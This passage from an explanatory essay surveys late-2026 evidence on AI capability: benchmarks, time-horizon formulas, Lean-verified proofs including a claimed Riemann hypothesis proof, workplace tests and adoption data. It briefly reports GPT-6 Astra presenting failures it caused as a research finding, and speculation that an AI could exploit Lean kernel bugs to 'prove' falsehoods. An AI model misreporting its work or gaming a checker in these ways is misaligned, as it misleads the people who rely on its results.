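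*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system. It uses an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder shrank by removing parts of the network and storing much of the rest at three bits per weight. For version 2, several agents separately write and test candidate programs for transforming the grids, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For version 3, each agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable code. In some submissions, Frieder also used reinforcement learning on records of earlier play. The system scored 87.22% on version 2 and 75.56% on version 3 on the contest's public leaderboards. Frieder attributes these scores to the combination of components rather than to any one of them.

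The version 3 system runs on one graphics processor for nine hours, yet it scores higher than Astra does with the standard harness. The two scores come from different games and Frieder designed the system for this contest, so they do not show that the smaller model is better, but they do show how much careful engineering can add once people know what kind of task to expect. That is somewhat encouraging for a company automating a well-understood process, but not for someone who wants a system to handle unforeseen tasks, because nobody would know which engineering to do.

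ARC Prize says Astra's result is not proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test invention, meaning creating new ideas rather than applying known ones. Such a test will be harder to score than one that counts actions, because a good new idea may be one the test's designers did not anticipate.

### How long a task a model can finish

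METR's time horizon avoids the problem that each benchmark is eventually solved, because its scale has no top mark. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over them, which ranges from seconds to many hours. It then runs each model on the tasks several times and fits a curve to its success rate. A simplified version is:

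p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which is often much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had an h of nearly an hour and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 15 minutes. These figures give a β of about 1.

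The seven-month doubling time came from models released between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and estimated that the horizon had been doubling a little faster than every four and a half months since 2023. The next month it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is wide because few of METR's tasks take people that long, and a model that succeeds at most of them leaves little data for fitting the curve. As models improve, the time horizon therefore also reaches a ceiling, set by the length of the longest tasks that anyone has paid people to complete.

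A 50% chance of success is too low for most uses. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work out the horizon at other levels. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task and cannot recover. Its success rate then halves with every additional h of task length, as a radioactive substance decays:

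p = 0.5^(t/h)

A model with a 16-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing two days' work, and its h is 960 minutes. Under these assumptions, the longest task it can complete with 99% success is given by 0.99 = 0.5^(t/960), so t = 960 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 14 minutes. At 80% success, the longest task is about five hours.

METR's curve with β = 1 gives a similar answer, about 10 minutes at 99%. Neither figure was measured. Confirming a 99% success rate takes hundreds of attempts at short tasks, and a few badly written tasks would spoil the result. The formulas differ more on long tasks. For a task four times as long as the horizon, Ord's formula gives a 6% chance of success and METR's gives 20%. Ord assumes a constant failure rate, which is another form of LeCun's argument that errors compound, so his formula is too pessimistic wherever an agent can notice and repair its mistakes.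 Ord observed that people's success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than this assumption implies.

His model is also encouraging in one way, because every horizon in it grows at the same rate. The 99% horizon would grow from 14 minutes to a full working day in about five doublings. That would take three years at the older pace and less than two at the newer one, if either continues.

Critics also question the tasks. Most have clear instructions and an automatic check, and a newcomer can do them without knowing a company's history. The human times depend heavily on who does the work. When METR compared people on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take a maintainer about one to three. This objection weakens claims about what a horizon means for a particular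 job. It affects the doubling time much less, because the doubling time stays the same if every figure is too high by the same factor.

### Combining many benchmarks

Any single benchmark can give a lopsided picture. Astra made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3, but TNW reports that it scored 61 on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to place models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. It uses a statistical method similar to one that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

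expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates these numbers jointly from the full table of results. If one model has scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, those scores link the two. The index can therefore compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even though few benchmarks are informative about both.

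Epoch set the scale's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In December 2025 it reported that the best models had been gaining about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 points a year before then. The acceleration coincides roughly with the arrival of reasoning models, and METR's shorter doubling time since 2023 also suggests faster progress. These two findings are not independent, however, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, the kind RLVR helps with most.

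Averaging scores into an index also hides differences that matter to users. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on the index, yet Astra scored 17 points lower when Epoch graded both on its own staff's work. Part of the reason is that someone has to define a task before it can go into a benchmark, choosing what information to supply and what counts as success. Benchmark scores are strong evidence of rapid change on tasks that people have already defined, but they provide little evidence about jobs in which most of the work is deciding what to do.

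### Easy questions that models still miss

Most benchmarks get harder as models improve, so they reveal little about whether models still make simple mistakes. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some model had got wrong, and tested 18 models on them. The best five answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

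The drop in scores when the exam is repeated means that on roughly one question in ten, a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If the models had always failed the same 3% of questions, their scores would have stayed near 97%. For comparison, a system with a 97% chance of success on each of five independent tries would get all five right 86% of the time. The exam overstates how often this inconsistency occurs in ordinary use, because its questions were chosen to trip models up, but a user cannot tell in advance which questions will do that.

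Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. This fits LeCun's view that the physical world is harder for these systems than language. A model can get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and still misread a simple picture because the harness gives it each frame as text, with a number for the colour of every cell, while people play the games by looking at a screen.

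## Case reports from research mathematics

Training on similar puzzles can raise a model's benchmark score, and outsiders can rarely tell by how much. Open problems in mathematics largely avoid this difficulty, because a model cannot memorise a solution that nobody has found. An obscure problem might have a forgotten solution in an old journal, but that is very unlikely for a famous problem that specialists have worked on for decades. A model that solves such a problem may still rely on methods it has read about, as human mathematicians do, but it has to combine them in a new way.

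AI settled or helped settle four famous problems between May and November 2026. Language models can also write long, convincing proofs that are wrong, so how much to trust such a result depends on how well its proof has been checked.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians. Lean's kernel is a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows under fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Lean also has a shared library, mathlib, with more than two million lines of formalised mathematics,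 so a new proof does not have to start from the axioms.

In a post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns that when AI wrote the code, the phrase "checked in Lean" leaves some questions open, including whether the formal statement means what people think it means. He gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

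OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Though OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, readers who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it proved the main result.

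Buzzard also asks whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, which has had bugs before. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use remaining flaws to prove something false, but he saw no sign that any AI had done so. He notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that by 20 November several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retraction, but no results with certificates had.

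### Distances, polynomials and matrices

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives more, and a carefully scaled grid gives slightly more still, because the same distance then occurs in several directions. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above zero. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians read the proof and verified it.

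The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, (x, y) → (x − y², y). A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and here it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. One can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output, which rules out an inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that this one is extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to find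 it.

The third problem is how fast a computer can multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers). The school method takes about n³ operations. Over decades, researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected the true limit to be 2. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4. Its November paper proved that no method can do better, as Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, and the exponent has a formal proof in Lean. For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^(9/4) is a billion, but the formula omits constant factors that could make the method useless for matrices of that size.

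All three answers went against a well-known conjecture or a common expectation. A system that mainly repeated the opinions in its training text would have looked for a proof that Erdős was right, or for a matrix method with an exponent of 2.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number x, about one in ln(x) is prime, and adding up these rates gives an estimate of how many primes lie below any n. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the error never grows much faster than √n, which is a million when n is a trillion. In its original form, the hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, a function that encodes the primes, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

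Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released his proof with Claude on 20 November 2026. In a note that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge writes that he led at first. He chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and "guided us to the right situation" for using them on the real problem. Claude then "began to leave me in awe" and "far outpaced me near the finish line."

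The argument builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated ones, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point of interest, there can be at most ten such points. Stepanov used this reasoning to get tight bounds on the number of solutions to certain equations. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody knew a good equivalent of differentiation for whole numbers. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repetition with a chain of "theta lifts", constructions that carry a highly symmetric function from one mathematical setting to another. Claude also suggested how long the chain should be.

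Alpöge's timeline, which Claude compiled, runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts with a result OpenAI had announced. He says he has not mastered large parts of the argument. Anthropic has not published the full logs, so outsiders have only this account of who contributed what. The announcement came a day after the company's stock-market debut, though Alpöge rejects the cynical explanation of the timing. Because Lean checked the proof, its correctness does not depend on anyone's commercial interests, but the check does not show how to divide the credit.

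#### What the checkers did

A version in ordinary prose had passed 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only Lean code. The code filled 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines, no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (the smaller results on which a proof builds). A proof of that size needs exact checking. If each result independently had a 99.999% chance of being right, about eight would be false on average, and any one of those could invalidate the proof.

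The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed all four of Buzzard's tests. The formal statement was already in mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it before any proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this one. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept an invalid proof, which answers the worry about kernel bugs.

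*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof, a 61-gigabyte file, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. One checker processed the file in less than four minutes. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the verdicts came from the checkers, not Claude.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. By the next day it had passed every check that Rubinstein (2026) lists in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Most of the original lines were evidently unnecessary, as Alpöge had suspected.

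#### Correct, but hard to understand

A shorter program does not by itself explain the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof, using three AI systems to help write it. The second version, from 22 November, still reduces the central step to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove in readable form. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

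In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them and put Alpöge's last. He had explained in September why this matters, warning that an AI-generated solution to a famous problem about fluid flow could spoil the problem as a source of further advances (Tao, 2026). Engineers can already simulate fluids well without a solution, so much of the problem's value lies in the ideas people develop while working on it. By this standard, an AI can prove a theorem and still do only part of a mathematician's job.

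### How far the success carries over

When Marcus wrote his assessment on 22 November, his complaint about the proof's length, "250,000 pages (hardly elegant)", was fair. The 76,000-line version has since weakened that complaint considerably. His comparison with Deep Blue is based instead on Alpöge's extensive guidance and on the proof's reliance on Lean and mathlib, for which he sees no equivalent in medicine or business.

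Nobody got a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by simply typing it in, but other research results have needed much less help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report in *Quanta Magazine*, which counted 377 results in OpenAI's October release, most of them from a single prompt each. AI therefore doesn't always need heavy guidance to produce new mathematics, though it may have needed it for the hardest problem in the field.

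Lean was clearly important, but the unit distance and Jacobian results show that AI can also make discoveries that people verify by reading or by ordinary algebra. The Deep Blue comparison fits Lean and mathlib better than it fits Claude. IBM built Deep Blue's chips for chess, and the machine could do nothing else, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software. It is harder to judge whether the proof was "brute force", because Anthropic has not disclosed how much computation it took. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on the fluid problem, also spoke of a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in September. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes him and raises the more alarming possibility that mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess.

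Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything testable. Mowshowitz quotes him comparing the proof to a company's announcement that it has made a huge quantity of partly enriched uranium. The uranium is not yet weapons-grade, but the process that made it may go further. Yudkowsky also responds to the suspicion that the famous problems AI solves are just ones that happen to suit it. He points out that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the result to watch for. This is a good reply about the choice of problem, but it does not show that the methods work outside mathematics.

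Tests vary widely in speed and certainty, though. Lean checks every lemma quickly and exactly, so a system can safely build on each one it proves. Software tests are also quick, but they cover only the cases that someone thought of. A drug trial takes years and yields a statistical answer. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, the neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026) points out that researchers in empirical fields can never have perfect confidence in their data. A biologist therefore could not safely build 819,000 findings on top of one another. Yudkowsky's prediction is most plausible where tests are fast and exact, and more speculative where they are slower and noisier.

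In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues introduced *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors, which the model found.

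This is strong evidence that the models' skill extends beyond Lean proofs. Physicists' calculations mix mathematics with approximations and physical assumptions, and mathlib contains little material of this kind. But the problems were well defined and each had a single correct answer, so developers could train models on similar ones using RLVR. *TheoPhysEval* does not test whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or decide which approximation is accurate enough for an experiment.

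Another episode suggests that the models can judge mathematics that nobody has formalised. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. According to Torres, within about eight hours several people had reported problems they had found with help from AI models. The models had no formal check to rely on, but a mathematician can confirm an error in a proof once someone points it out, whereas fewer people would agree on whether a company's strategy contains an error.

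### The attempts that nobody reports

A case report proves that something is possible, but not how often it happens. If OpenAI's model had tried 400 problems to get its 377 results, it would have succeeded 94% of the time. If it had tried 40,000, its success rate would have been below 1%. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI disclosed neither the failure rate nor the procedure. He concluded that the announcement gave no way to tell whether the system was a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean with no generality.

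Companies occasionally report a failure, usually because something good came of it. Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but found a new result about the zeta function's zeros. Anthropic announced the result in August, three months before Alpöge's proof.

The failure rate missing from these reports matters much less to mathematicians than to most other users. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and each costs $100, a proof costs about $10,000 on average, and when the proofs are written in Lean, a computer can check them and reject the failures. A lawyer with one sound contract among a hundred drafts would have to read through them to find it.

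## How AI performs in ordinary work

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. Someone has to decide what a good result looks like, gather the relevant files, and judge whether the result is fit to use. Epoch AI tests models under these conditions by giving them tasks from its own staff's work. In the November 2026 round, Hong found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

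### Doing Epoch's jobs

Epoch ran the test on six models in October, using 11 tasks drawn from its regular work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

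Epoch graded the results by hand against a rubric, a list of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A model's score is the share of requirements it met. Only full marks count as success, because with anything less a person still has to find and fix the faults. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements the models missed may be the harder ones.

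In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget, the limit on how much text each model could write, so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If the models had answered correctly in 70 of every 78 completed runs, for example, counting the other 22 runs as failures would have lowered their accuracy from about 90% to 70%. No software test would have caught the mistake, because the code did what Astra had told it to do. People make similar mistakes, and Lawsen accused Apple's researchers of one in the Tower of Hanoi study. But an experienced researcher who saw so many empty answers would probably have raised the limit and run the experiment again.

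Epoch found other recurring faults in the models' work on the November research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This last fault may be the most serious, since a model that cannot recognize better work is unlikely to improve its own draft by checking it.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, which is a lower standard than Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The finding that no model passed any task therefore leaves out at least one task that AI can do.

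GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two have similar scores on Epoch's index. The gap may partly reflect different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the earlier Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software. The gap could also come from a few bad results, because the test has only 11 tasks and getting zero instead of full marks on one of them lowers the average by nine points.

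Mollick had a much better impression of Fable 5.2. He asked it for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and from that one request it made a video with a twist ending that he judged to be about the level of a human expert. Epoch's designers gave Fable 5.1 many examples of their house style and asked for a matching graphic, and it produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Mollick let the model choose what to make, but employees usually have to meet someone else's requirements, so Epoch's test is closer to a job.

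### Freelance projects and professional documents

A single organisation's tasks may be unusual, so broader tests are useful. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, worth $144,000 in total. They include architectural drawings, animation, audio and web applications. According to Scale AI, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the model's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

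When the index launched in late 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer models had a stronger harness, which may account for some of the gain.

AI does much better on OpenAI's GDPval, whose 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average. In one example that Epoch AI describes, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list and look up the relevant World Health Organization standards. Experts rank the model's work against a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 beat or tied with the professional in 70.9% of comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora,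 2025) examines this result in detail.

Both tests compare AI with paid professionals on roughly a day's work, and the newer model scored lower. The main difference is probably the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve making documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which models can produce by writing text and code. Many of the freelance projects require judging how something looks, sounds or moves, and visual perception was the largest source of errors in *Humanity's First Exam*.

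GDPval's grading also has weaknesses. Experts agreed on which piece of work was better only about 70% of the time, according to the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, so taste plays a large part. Graders may also have favoured attractive slides. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, though the plain-text tasks may have been harder for it.

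A win rate also treats all losses alike. Justified Posteriors notes that 2.7% of the losses in the original study involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. If that rate still held, a model that lost 290 of 1,000 tasks would make about eight such errors. An employer might prefer a system that won less often but never made such an error.

Stricter grading lowers scores sharply. GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents, has about 13 criteria for each document and credits an answer only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2%. A model that met each of 13 independent criteria 92% of the time would meet them all 34% of the time, so a model can score low on such a test and still get most details right.

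| Test | Work | What counts as success | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional documents | An expert ranks it equal to or above a professional's work | 70.9% (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many of them visual | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 16.1% (July 2026) |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | Every criterion met | 33.2% (September 2026) |
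| Epoch's own tasks | Research, design and data tools | Every requirement met | No task passed (November 2026) |

The choice of fields can even change which model comes first. The research firm SemiAnalysis built its GDPx benchmark from fields where it expects the most capable models to be worth their price, such as chip design, law and biology. The best model scored just 12% at launch (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra took first place, though it did badly at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). A company choosing a model would learn more by testing models on 20 of its own past jobs than from any of these rankings.

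An answer can also be correct and still fall short of professional work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. A tax break on up to $250,000 of gains requires her to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify, but it did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. She had not asked about that, but a good accountant would have told her in case the sale was delayed. Surge AI sells training data and tests to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, though anyone can check this one against the tax rule.

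### Whether AI makes programmers faster

In all these tests a model works alone, but most people use AI as an assistant. METR studied that use in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

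The trial remains good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. But it provides little evidence about current tools, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they already knew their projects so well that an assistant could help them less.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown, and METR (2026) considers the data unreliable because many developers declined to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI.

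O'Reilly reports that between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time she needs for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if she submits only the tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial will find no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

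METR thinks these problems probably made AI look less helpful than it was. The refusals show that developers value the tools, perhaps because the work is less tiring or because they can do something else while an agent runs. This doesn't prove that AI now saves time, because the developers in the first trial mistakenly thought it did too.

### Guessing instead of declining

A person who relies on an assistant needs it to admit when it does not know something. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate", slightly simplified, is:

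wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. It does not measure how many of the model's answers are false. Three imaginary models that each take 100 questions illustrate the difference:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
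| B | 30 | 7 | 63 | 10% |
| C | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% |

Model A correctly answers twice as many questions as model B, but it is far more likely to guess when it lacks the answer. Model C is as likely as A to guess in that situation, but it gives fewer wrong answers than B because it rarely lacks the answer. A model that declined every question would be useless despite having a perfect error rate of 0%.

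Artificial Analysis put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A few weeks earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model's knowledge and its willingness to guess can differ this much because they depend on different parts of training. Most knowledge comes from pretraining, while later training strongly influences whether a model answers when it is unsure. If that training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing scores better than declining. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and declining scores better whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

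Argon's 4% suggests that a model trained to predict text can avoid frequent guessing. How often a model should guess also depends on the user. Someone who can check a guess in a reference book may welcome one, while a nurse checking a dose would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

### Driverless cars

Waymo's cars have driven in public for years without a person approving each decision. Their record is useful evidence about the robustness of AI systems, though it provides little evidence about language models in particular because the driving system is not a chatbot. *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

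On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million weekly rides on city streets.

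Waymo's cars can crash less often than human drivers and still handle a rare situation badly, because an average over millions of ordinary miles can hide such failures. A human driver who had never seen that kind of closure would probably understand that a line of police cars means stop. Every Waymo car runs the same software, so several cars can make the same mistake in the same place, whereas human drivers tend to make different ones. But one software update can correct every car. For passengers on ordinary streets, the lower crash rate matters more than the strangeness of the failures, provided that Waymo chose a fair human comparison.

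### Widespread use and small effects on profit

Businesses are adopting AI gradually. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. The Census figure gives a corner shop and a bank equal weight, which helps explain why it is lower than Gallup's 53%.

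The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that Uber and Amazon both found that using more tokens did not mean producing more. Uber used up its AI budget in four months, and Amazon dropped a leaderboard of token use.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. That measure can miss progress, because a company whose gain doubled would still count once. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks 12 indicators of economic transformation, and seven showed no evidence of it as of May 2026. There are some signs of an effect on jobs. S&P Global found that the share of companies saying AI had reduced their headcount over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share saying AI had raised it. The Stanford lab also found that employment trends in an occupation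 are correlated with how much people use AI to automate its tasks, but not with how much they use AI to help them do those tasks.

Small effects could mean that AI does not yet succeed often enough to save much time. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking an AI's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the person redoes the task whenever the attempt fails. If the AI succeeds 16% of the time, the average is 20 + 0.84 × 60, or about 70 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without AI. At a 70% success rate, the average falls to 38 minutes. The AI saves time only if it succeeds more than a third of the time, so a model could double its success rate from 16% to 32% without benefiting this user. Repairing a poor attempt is often quicker than starting again, which would lower the threshold.

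Small effects could also mean that companies have been slow to use what already works. An insurer gains little from instant drafts if each one waits two weeks for approval. One of the hosts of Justified Posteriors argues that much office work is coordination with other people, and that producing documents faster does not replace it. Unreliable tools and slow adoption can both contribute, because a manager has little reason to reorganise a department around a tool that still needs constant checking.

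Experiments could distinguish the effects of weak capability from those of slow adoption. Researchers could give randomly chosen teams that already use AI a newer model and change nothing else. If those teams then finished more work of acceptable quality, counting the time spent on checking and repairs, weak capability had been holding them back. Other teams could keep their current model but get training and permission to change their procedures. A gain there would point to slow adoption. Nobody would have to give up AI, so the trial should avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's trial.

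## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies have less reason than most companies to adopt AI slowly. Their staff build the tools, can try new models before customers do, and spend much of their time on code, which AI handles well. If AI can make skilled work much faster, its developers should be among the first to benefit.

Whether AI can originate ideas matters to both sides of the argument about LLMs. If current systems lack an essential idea, AI that does research might find it, and the gap that LeCun or Hassabis describes would be temporary. If AI cannot originate ideas, it may only help engineers refine an approach that will never be enough, though it could still help people test their own ideas sooner.

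### Where the time goes

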